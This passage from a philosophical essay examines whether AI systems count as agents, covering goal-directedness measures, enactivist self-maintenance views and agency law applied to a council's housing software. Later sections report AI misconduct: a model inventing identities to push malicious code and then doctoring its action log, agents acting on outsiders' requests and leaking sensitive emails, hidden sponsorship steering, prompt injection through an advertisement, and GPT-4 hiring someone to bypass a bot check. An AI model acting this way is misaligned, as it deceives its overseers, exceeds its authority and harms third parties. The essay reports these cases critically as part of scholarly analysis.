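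A controller that has learned by trial and error to keep a room warm usually has a fixed policy once training stops, so it too will keep switching on the heater after the heater has been altered to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues accept that such a controller is generally not an agent. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different controller in a building with the altered heater. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

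An AI agent built on a language model may pass where the controller fails, even though its model is usually just as fixed. Kenton and colleagues mention that we can tell a human that her actions will now have different effects. We can tell a language model the same thing. If the council swaps the codes for "sign" and "reject" in the signing tool and says so in the tool's description, a competent housing agent will swap them too. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues think that language models probably belong in the highest of Dennett's classes of adaptive systems, those that learn from others, partly because a prompt can teach them things. They also stress that adaptation comes in degrees. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may need many generations to grow warmer fur.

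### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. The measure compares how well we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with how well we can predict it by treating all its options as equally likely.

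They first need a prediction of what something with that goal would do. They can't assume that it would always choose the best option, because clumsy agents have goals too. So for each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. For a single choice, such a policy picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the option's expected value for the goal. If β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

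MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the goal, and m ranges over the model policies for that goal. For each decision, d is what the system does, s is the situation it is in, and n is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats.

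Suppose the housing agent repeatedly chooses between two applicants, and 90% of the time it picks the one the council's policy favours. The best goal-based model also gives that applicant a probability of 0.9, so its average score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. The goal-based model is better by about 0.37 nats. For an agent that always followed the policy, the difference would be 0.69, the maximum with two options. For one that followed it 80% of the time, the case MacDermott and colleagues work through, it would be 0.19.

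MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. At 0.37 nats, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-based model by about 1.4 on average, so ten choices would typically multiply them by about 40. An agent that picked the favoured applicant only 10% of the time would get the same score, because regularly defeating a goal is as unlikely to happen by accident as regularly achieving it. One can choose to give such agents a negative score instead. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum score for each decision, although Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent. The two approaches differ on the thermostat because MEG depends on how a system behaves under observed conditions, while the causal definition depends on what it would do if those conditions changed.

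### Does everything have a goal?

We can attribute a goal to almost anything. A stone's goal might be to stay where it is, and any system's goal might be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if we allow goals that concern its own actions. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces, and recommend testing goals that concern the effects of actions instead. A stone has only one option, so it cannot score above log 1, which is zero, whatever goal we attribute to it.

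A policy also gets a low goal-directedness score when its goal is easy to reach. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each target. The scores fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving around would have done well.

It is harder to say which goal a system has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards some cheese. It might want this piece, any piece or not to be hungry, and one can keep adding distinctions forever. They also argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable if there are two mice and each has to guess what the other will do. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure captures only how well a system fits our way of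 modelling it.

I think this conclusion goes further than the argument supports.

MEG depends on the goal and variables we choose, but once we have chosen them, its value is not up to us, just as a train's speed is not up to us once we have chosen a frame of reference. If two goals predict the same behaviour, we can often construct a new case where their predictions differ. Suppose a council's policy is to house the neediest applicants first, and those applicants usually also have complete files. A housing agent that aims only at complete files will seem to be pursuing the council's policy until a very needy applicant submits an incomplete file.

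No such test can rule out a goal nobody has thought of. MacDermott and colleagues admit that a system strongly directed at something we fail to measure will get a misleadingly low score. A low score therefore means only that we have found no evidence of a goal.

A more serious worry is that behaviour in familiar conditions may be a poor guide to behaviour in new ones. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would sound intelligent until the table ran out, but it would do no reasoning. A system could also behave well in tests because doing so serves some other goal. One response, in line with the causal definition, is to vary the conditions. Another is to examine the system's internal workings, which MacDermott and colleagues concede might eventually work better than their own method.

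Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's weights can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for the weights to reveal it. But they tested only the raw weights of very simple networks, so their result leaves open whether the activity inside a large model as it runs shows what it is about to do.

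### Tests on language models

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these two causes. Their score is the model's improvement over acting at random, divided by the largest improvement its abilities would allow. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are modest.

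Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on stacking blocks in a world described in text. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%, so repeating them gave a better estimate. The researchers also tested how well each model estimated heights when that was its only task, and used the errors to simulate the towers it could have built. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17 and the model's actual towers average 16, the model scores 0.5 because its average is halfway between the other two.

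Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. That may not be a lack of goals, though, because Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would give them a reason to take fewer measurements. The tests were also run in the spring of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

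Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and also examined its internals. The model had to find its way to a goal square on grids that varied in size and number of walls. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100% on grids with no walls to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

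The model pursued its goal less consistently when the researchers added a useless key. In a grid with no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. If so, an association from its training was interfering with the goal in its instructions, and a test without keys would not have revealed this.

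They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often pursued the right goal with a wrong map, although some mistakes will be best moves on a blurry map by chance. Changing the internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change the model's moves, so it is unclear how much the model used the map they found.

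Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of a causal role in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They looked for states that come before an action, allow different means of carrying it out, and last until it is complete, three features drawn largely from Bratman's account of intention. They gave a coding model lists of two to four steps to program, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) whose output represented the next step. From this output they could produce a correct description of the step about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time a few words later, still before the model had begun the step. When they transferred the heads' output from a program in one language to a program in another, the model usually carried out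 the same step there, in different code.

The state also lasted while the model wrote the code for the step. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with what it has written and works out again what remains to be done, rather than holding on to the state. This is supported by their finding that they could make the model switch to a different step halfway through by changing what the attention heads read from the task description. So the model has something that serves some of the functions of an intention, but it depends on being able to reread the task description. Models of this size also did not reliably keep to their goal when the researchers put obstacles in the way. Dennett's Earthling relied on that kind of persistence when he assumed that a closed road would not keep the husband from his dinner.

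## The view that an agent must maintain itself

A score for goal-directedness doesn't distinguish between a goal that matters to the system pursuing it and one that matters only to the people who built it. Enactivists, who explain the mind by how living bodies deal with their surroundings, think this difference separates agents from everything else. On their view, an agent keeps itself in existence by what it does, and its most basic goals come from what it needs to continue existing.

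The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who argued that what distinguishes living things is autopoiesis, or self-production (Tomczyk, 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*). A cell is a network of chemical processes that makes its own components, including the membrane that holds it together. Events outside the cell can set off changes in it, but its own organisation determines what those changes are.

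A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks a flame is an agent. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added that an agent must be adaptive, meaning that it can respond to worsening conditions in ways that help it survive, whereas a flame does nothing to keep a draught from putting it out.

### Three conditions and a bacterium

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a definition in *Defining Agency*. They noticed that most definitions of agents in robotics and AI describe a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They asked what would make this description literally true and proposed three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient. Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

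An agent must have individuality, which means it marks itself off from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer "the workplace", but only because it suits us to group them. If every system got its boundaries from an observer in this way, that observer would need another observer to set her own boundaries, and so on without end. A bacterium creates its own boundary, because its metabolism makes its membrane and the membrane keeps the metabolism together. More generally, a set of processes forms an individual if each depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would run down in isolation.

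Normativity requires that a system's norms come from its own conditions of survival. A bacterium can fail in a way that a planet obeying the law of gravity cannot, because the bacterium will fall apart unless certain things happen. Sugar is therefore good for it, and a poison that damages its membrane is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

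The condition called interactional asymmetry is harder to state. Roughly, the agent must be the source of what it does. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One might instead look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it differ only for a split second, and after that gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker, that the agent sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with the environment:

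dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each changes in a way that depends on both, but the equation for p is asymmetrical because the system itself changes some of the conditions in Q over some period T. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air. The bacterium changes how its flagella, the threads that propel it, rotate, and so tends to end up where there is more sugar. It does not detect where it is, only whether the sugar concentration is changing over time.

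An agent must meet all three conditions at once. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one who acts. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't follow any norm of hers.

Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to describe something as a change in the conditions or as another interaction. This is awkward for them because they criticize other accounts for relying on an observer.

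They also say that being alive is enough for agency but may not be necessary, because habits can also form a network that sustains itself. For example, someone who struggles to finish a philosophy paper is following norms that come from being a philosopher and have little to do with hunger. So the definition does not exclude software from the start.

### Why language models fail the test

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. Their main technical example is GPT-3, from 2020, but they argue that later models keep its basic design.

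Language models fail the individuality condition most clearly. People build, power and repair them, and nothing a model writes helps to produce or sustain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be. We could choose the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which could just as well compute something else, but in each case we would be drawing the boundary ourselves.

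Models also lack norms of their own, because nothing they do puts them at risk. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a measure of error that people chose, but the model doesn't use this measure when it later operates. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often identify mistakes in its output when asked, but never does so unprompted. This evidence is now weaker because developers build self-checking into models, as Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report. But a system can correct a mistake without having anything to lose from it, so self-checking doesn't undermine their main argument.

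Barandiaran and Almendros think language models only partly fail the asymmetry condition. A model looks purely reactive because it produces text only when prompted and keeps nothing from one call to the next. But each word it produces becomes part of the text from which it produces the next word. They compare it to something that rolls downhill but can reshape the slope as it goes.

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models such as ChatGPT "interlocutor automata". In their account, an automaton carries out operations without help, but someone else decides what counts as completing them. A model can perform the same task as a person, such as summarising a letter, without acting for a purpose as the person does. Its output still has the structure of purposeful writing because the model was trained on an enormous amount of such writing, and further training keeps the output within limits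 that people find acceptable. They also describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". The user helps to create the other party to the conversation, much as we can imagine an absent friend's replies.

Floridi has described these systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think the systems are better understood as collective human intelligence without agency. They don't dismiss the models, though. Unlike a pen, a program that suggests the rest of a sentence takes part in forming the writer's intention when she accepts the suggestion as what she meant.

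### Tools, memory and long-running operation

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs. They accept that memory, planning and tools make a system more the source of its own activity, but deny that these additions give it individuality or norms.

Suppose the housing agent has been running for a year. It starts work each morning without a prompt, decides which doctors to follow up with, and consults notes it wrote months ago. Its behaviour is hard to call merely reactive. But if it rented every flat to the wrong family, nothing in it would break down. Its notes would stay on the disk even if it did nothing, whereas a cell that stops working decays.

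We could try to make the software more like the bacterium by having the council pay it a fee for each successful letting and making it rent its own computers with the money. Its continued operation would then depend on what it does. An enactivist could object that someone else arranged this dependence, and that the software could sit unharmed in storage if the money ran out. But a bacterial spore can also lie dormant for years, so the ability to pause does not seem decisive. The software would still lack a network of processes that produce and repair each other. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that systems like today's models could ever have a living body, but they leave open that some digital system might become an agent.

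### Agents as boundaries that persist

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers a more mathematical version of a similar idea. Some of its supporters define an agent as a boundary that persists. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a notion that comes from Judea Pearl's work on probability. If I is the state of the inside, O the state of the outside and B the state of the blanket, then

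P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside by studying the inside. For a cell, the blanket is roughly the membrane. Its sensory states carry influences inwards, and its active states carry them outwards. Supporters argue that nothing can maintain such a boundary in a changing world unless it observes its surroundings, learns about them and acts on what it learns. If they are right, we could test whether a program is an agent by measuring the flow of information between its inside and its outside.

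A rock also has a boundary that lasts. Supporters reply that it has no inside in the relevant sense, because pressing on the surface moves everything behind it. The definition may not support this reply, since the rock's interior could still be independent of the outside once we know the state of its surface. The equation also stays the same if we swap I and O, so a blanket around a bacterium is equally a blanket around the rest of the world. We need a further condition, such as interactional asymmetry, to say which side is the agent.

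The claim that persistence requires learning faces a different objection. If bacteria lived for millions of years in a place where the temperature and food supply never varied, sensing the environment would waste energy, so they would probably evolve to lose that ability. They would still repair themselves and reproduce without learning anything. A supporter could instead claim that persistence requires learning when conditions vary, which is more plausible but no longer covers everything that maintains itself. Sceptics also object that supporters have given examples instead of a general proof.

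These bacteria are less of a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition does not mention learning. The bacteria could be agents under that definition if they still controlled what passed through their membranes. Barandiaran and Almendros consider active inference broadly compatible with their view, but note that other researchers have raised severe objections to treating the two as the same.

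### Life, companies and harm

One reply to the enactivists is that they have given a good account of life and mistaken it for an account of agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that some of what an agent does must be up to it. It may be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must also depend on what it has learned and experienced as an individual. Single-celled organisms maintain themselves, but they seem to react to light in the same way as the rest of their kind, so on this account they are not agents. The account requires neither life nor consciousness. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still concluded that the language models of 2024 were not agents, though they thought that an architecture like that of the Smallville characters, with further modules, might one day qualify.

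Barandiaran and colleagues say they are defining only minimal agency, so they can agree that a cat has much more agency than a bacterium. But a minimal definition should be easy to meet, and theirs excludes software that can use tools and make and revise plans, while including an organism that can do none of this.

Companies and councils are another difficulty for this view. The law creates a city council and decides where it begins and ends, so a council seems rather like the desk and the lamp. Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work. Tomczyk argues that living members enable groups, and combinations of people and machines, to meet the three conditions without being alive themselves. If that is right, the whole housing office might be an agent even though its software is not. But a group's goals need not help it survive. A company might exist only to build a bridge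 and dissolve when the bridge opens. An enactivist could reply that this goal belongs to the company's members, but she would then no longer be treating the company as an agent with goals of its own.

Finally, a system can do harm without having needs of its own. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, then an unreleased model from Anthropic. To achieve its assigned goal, the model looked up the people who maintained some software, invented several identities and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered the record of its actions to look harmless. It did not need a metabolism to do any of this. Similarly, the housing agent can sign a lease that the council may have to honour, even if the agent does not care about its own survival.

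Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that current models' lack of their own norms may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms could also revolt. That may be true, but the Mythos test shows how much trouble a system can cause with a goal someone else gave it.

### What makes a goal a system's own

The enactivist account better explains what Radioman's urge to turn on radios lacks. On this account, a goal is a system's own if pursuing it helps to sustain the organisation that pursues it. Failure to achieve the goal is then a failure for the system itself, whether or not anyone is watching. A bacterium's pursuit of sugar meets this condition, but Radioman's urge apparently does not.

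Addiction is a harder case. Each dose strengthens the habit that led to it, yet Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his desire for the drug. The enactivist can reply that what counts is the person's whole web of habits and commitments, and that the addiction is damaging it.

For an enactivist, whether a goal is a system's own depends on what the goal does for the system now, not on where it came from. Evolution gave the bacterium its response to sugar, but the goal is still the bacterium's own because the bacterium needs sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can come from society, provided that the individual takes them up and is affected by whether she succeeds or fails. The housing official meets this condition if she would lose her job or think less of herself for housing the wrong families.

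If the council reversed its policy overnight and put the least needy applicants first, the official would have to ask herself whether she could go on doing the job, but the software's continued existence would not depend on which policy it followed.

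## The legal agent as someone authorised to act for another

Whether a goal is really the agent's own matters much less in law. An estate agent can sell a house without caring who will live in it. In a dispute, lawyers will ask whether she was acting for the seller, what the seller had allowed her to do, and whether the seller must go through with the sale. Judges have worked out answers to these questions over centuries, and it would be convenient if the council could apply them to its software.

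### What makes someone an agent

Suppose the council runs short of flats and hires Ruth to rent some from private landlords for people on the waiting list. The council has asked her and she has agreed, so there is assent on both sides. She acts on the council's behalf, since the flats are for its tenants and not for her. The council has a right of control, because it can give her new instructions, check her work and dismiss her. She has the power to change the council's legal position, because it owes the rent when she signs a lease within her instructions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, these four elements make Ruth the council's agent.

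The council's control over Ruth need not be complete. Kolt quotes a comment in the *Restatement* that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

Now suppose the council gives Ruth's job to the housing software. The software seems to have three of the four elements, since it does the council's work, the council can rewrite its instructions or switch it off, and it has a tool for signing leases. But it has not agreed to anything, and Desai and Riedl hold that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human being. It also faces the formal requirement, mentioned earlier, that an agent be a person. The *Restatement* counts governments and many organisations as persons, but a comment on software reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

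Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article and none of the earlier work that disagreed. Legal scholars still disagree. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law has always allowed for agents who are intelligent, use discretion and sometimes disobey. Anthony Bellia thinks that a relation between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

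The missing consent seems to be more than a formality, because when Ruth agrees to work for the council, she takes on duties that it can enforce against her. Software that cannot owe duties has none to agree to, even if it writes "I agree". Greater autonomy would not change this, which is a problem for the idea of a spectrum.

### A lease above the limit

The council tells Ruth to pay no more than £1,000 a month, but she signs a one-year lease at £1,100. Whether the lease binds the council depends on her authority, which can come from several sources.

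Express authority is what the principal has told the agent she may do. Implied authority covers what she reasonably believes the principal wants, though the principal hasn't said so. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although two other services would have cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the matter was urgent and the employer had said nothing about price.

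If the council had only told Ruth to find somewhere tonight for a family with nowhere to sleep, she might have had implied authority to pay £1,100. But the council had set an explicit limit, so she had neither express nor implied authority to pay that much. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If that is beyond the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the extra $50. Ruth might similarly owe the council £100 a month.

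The landlord may still be able to hold the council to the lease under the doctrine of apparent authority, which depends on what the council has led him to believe. If Ruth writes from a council address, uses its standard lease and has signed a dozen others that it honoured, he has good reason to think she is authorised to sign this one. A limit known only to Ruth and her manager does not affect his claim, but he would have a much weaker case if the council had published the limit. (Public bodies sometimes have special protection from such claims, which this example ignores.) If he cannot hold the council to the lease, he may be able to sue Ruth for his losses, because an agent implicitly guarantees to outsiders that she has the authority she is using.

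The council might also decide it wants the flat. If it finds out what Ruth did and still moves a family in, it has ratified the lease and is bound by it as though it had authorised her from the start.

So far the landlord has known that he is dealing with the council. Suppose instead that Ruth says she is acting for someone but not for whom, or lets him think she is renting the flat for herself. He can then hold her to the lease, since he had no way to check whether anyone else could pay. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected this part of the law, because their theories of agents usually include only the system and the person who gives it an objective. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant doesn't know whom to pursue, except perhaps the bot's developer. They suggest that developers who train models to be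 honest should also train them to disclose whom they are acting for.

### The software as an instrument

If the housing software signs a lease at £1,100, it cannot pay the extra £100 and the landlord cannot sue it. But he may not need to, because if the software is only an instrument, the council signed the lease itself, as it might have with a pen. The £1,000 limit is then an internal rule of the council's, and it is hard to see why the landlord should lose out because the council's own equipment exceeded it.

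The landlord might even be worse off if the software counted as an agent. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, points out that a principal isn't liable when an agent acts beyond its actual or apparent authority. A council whose software was legally its agent could therefore sometimes disown the software's strangest actions, which are the ones outsiders most need protection from. Air Canada tried something similar when it suggested its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal was right to reject this.

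The comparison with a pen has a weakness. Suppose the software adds an extra zero and offers £11,000 a month for a one-bedroom flat. The landlord must realise this is a mistake, and courts are generally reluctant to let someone knowingly profit from one. If an official had typed the extra zero, we could ask what she had meant to type. But nobody at the council had a price in mind for this flat, and perhaps nobody there knew it existed. A court could look instead at what the council intended when it set up the software, or at how a reasonable landlord would have understood the offer. Shawn Bayern argues that agency law would needlessly complicate such cases. That seems right, because the difficulty is about mistakes and would remain if we called the software an agent.

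Some businesses would rather accept an AI tool's mistake than dispute it. Desai and Riedl mention a company head whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

### Instructions with gaps

Most instructions are less clear than a numerical limit. Kolt discusses an AI agent whose user tells it to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user hasn't said which website it should use, what it may sell or how it may advertise, and nobody could write down every answer in advance. A human agent in this position must interpret her instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification.

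Riedl and Desai note that computer scientists face the same problem, which they call under-specification. A task is under-specified if its stated objective leaves out things that the person who set it cares about. Developers try to fill the gaps through value alignment, which is training intended to make a system act in line with human values in situations its instructions don't cover. Riedl and Desai compare this with implied authority, which fills the gaps in a human agent's instructions. One of their examples is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A person who asks for eggs presumably wants the best available price. But if bird flu has just made all eggs expensive, it isn't obvious whether the agent should pay the higher price or buy none.

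The comparison is useful, but implied authority depends on what one principal wants, whereas developers train a model for all its users at once. According to Riedl and Desai, developers have largely settled on making models helpful, honest and harmless. One council might happily pay more than its usual rent to keep a family off the street, while another might prefer to put them in a hostel for a week. Such a model could do either. To choose correctly, it has to know something about the council it works for, or ask.

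Kolt mentions research on "humble" AI agents, which are uncertain about their principal's goals and so more likely to ask. Asking is useful only up to a point, because a council that had to answer a question about every flat might as well choose the flats itself. Human agents face the same limit, and a good one learns which questions are worth interrupting the principal to ask.

The legal test requires that the agent actually believe she has authority and that her belief be reasonable. Philosophers disagree about whether software believes anything. To apply the test to software, a court could drop the requirement of actual belief and ask only what a reasonable letting officer would have done with the same instructions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, favour objective standards of this kind for AI systems that lack intentions.

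### Obedience, care, disclosure and loyalty

Ruth's duties to the council go beyond staying within her authority. Agents are fiduciaries, and their main duties are obedience, care, disclosure and loyalty. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that AI agents cannot fulfil any of these. The argument is stronger for some duties than for others.

The duty of obedience requires an agent to follow lawful instructions and keep within her actual authority. Ruth broke it when she signed at £1,100, even if she got the council a good flat. Cheong and colleagues claim that AI agents routinely fail both to follow lawful instructions and to refuse unlawful ones. They cite a case documented by Shapira and colleagues in 2026, in which an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out someone else's request about files, then carried it out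 anyway. This shows that AI agents are unreliable at obeying, as human agents are too, but not that they can't obey. The council has good reason to be careful.

Care means the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, or more if the agent has special skills. Cheong and colleagues object that no professional standard exists for AI agents. But the council could judge the software by the standard of a competent letting officer, whose work it is doing. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of their argument, suggests that providers who market their systems as capable of complex tasks are claiming advanced competence, and that they fall short of it when a system misreads its instructions or invents facts.

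Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know. Ruth should tell the council that the rent is above the limit and that she broke her instructions. For software, reporting what it did is different from explaining why it did it. Desai and Riedl think people can require software to report information and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. The council could have every rent above £1,000 sent to the official automatically. Cheong and colleagues have a harder kind of disclosure in mind, which requires an agent to have access to its own workings, and they think AI agents lack this access. Kolt similarly says that what an AI agent knows, and whether it reports this accurately, are open scientific questions. So the council can expect a reliable record of the rent, but should be wary of the software's explanation for agreeing to it.

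Loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit rather than her own. Riedl and Desai imagine someone who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, presents a bill for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal has paid what she expected, but the agent has still cheated her. Ruth would be disloyal in the same way if she took a commission from the landlord, even on a lease at £900.

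An AI agent can breach its duty of loyalty without having interests of its own, by serving somebody else's interests instead of its principal's. Self-dealing seems less of a risk, because software has no bank account or relatives to favour, and Kolt thinks the evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own is limited, though growing.

### Whose interests the software serves

Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what she asked for, within her limit, and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Similarly, the housing software could rent a flat at £990 when an equally good one was available at £940, because the software's supplier had an arrangement with the landlord, without exceeding the rent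 limit.

Some evidence suggests that models will behave like this. Cheong and colleagues report a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Companies that deploy models can arrange this through standing instructions that the user never sees. Under rules OpenAI published in February 2025, its models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's.

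A developer's good intentions can cause the same conflict. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an AI agent that learned in training to oppose animal cruelty pays more than it needs to for a phonograph because the seller is committed to ending such cruelty. Many people would approve of the cause, but Ruth would be disloyal if she secretly spent the council's money on landlords who were kind to animals.

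An outsider can also take over the software. A landlord might bribe Ruth, which would give her a gain that an auditor could look for, but he could influence the software by hiding an instruction in his advertisement. Cheong and colleagues explain that an AI agent handles all the text it receives in the same process and has no secure way to verify who its user is. In another case that Shapira and colleagues documented, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner presented a request as urgent.

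Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents don't fit agency law, which was designed for one principal and one agent. The company that trains the model, the company that runs it, the developer of the surrounding software and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and the user can see very little of this influence. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that such a system could be wholly loyal to its user only by overriding everyone else's safeguards, which would make it an "AI henchman" that obeys illegal or harmful orders.

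The worry about henchmen seems overstated, because loyalty has never required an agent to break the law. Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to their principals except where this would be illegal. Kolt would go further and have AI agents serve wider social interests as well as the user's. Desai and Riedl object that this gives developers no way to decide whose interests come first. The disagreement may matter less for the council than for a private shopper, because the council can write fairness to applicants into its instructions to the agent.

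Human agents are also commonly shaped by several people. Ruth's parents and teachers influenced how she deals with landlords, but none of them is her principal. Many human agents also have more than one principal. Kolt notes that a trustee may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially, and that an agent can serve principals with conflicting interests if they all consent. The software's supplier differs from Ruth's teachers because it may have a stake in which flat the software picks and can still change how the software behaves. If the council knew about that stake and had agreed to it, the arrangement would be much closer to those that agency law already allows. So the strongest part of Cheong and colleagues' argument concerns influence that the user cannot see, more than the number of parties involved.

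The legal roles also depend on what the software is doing and for whom. *Agents Aren't Agents* works through several cases. If you ask a chatbot to look up cheap flights, there is no agency, because the chatbot does nothing that affects anyone else's legal position. If an airline's own AI agent books you a seat, you are at best the third party, even though the software is helping you. If an invented literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch your novel to publishers, LitAI is your agent. The software cannot be a subagent (someone an agent appoints to help her), because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed her.

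The LitAI case suggests a way to get the benefits of agency law without treating software as a person. The council could hire a letting company, which would use the software and owe the council all the duties that Ruth owed. A company can consent, pay damages and lose its next contract. But the terms matter. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that AI providers often use their terms of service to limit what customers can claim. And if the council buys the software and runs it itself, the supplier looks more like a manufacturer of tools than a letting company.

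An AI agent may also start further AI agents or hire people. Kolt mentions that researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when she cannot reach the principal. If the housing software paid someone to inspect a flat, the council would want to know whether it had allowed the software to do so, and whether the inspector would report a problem to the council or only to the software.

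### Incentives, supervision and built-in limits

Even a clear duty doesn't help much if the agent has no incentive to fulfil it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal hands over a task to someone who knows more about it and may want something else. The usual remedies are rewards, supervision and penalties. The council can offer Ruth a bonus, review her leases and dismiss her if she overspends.

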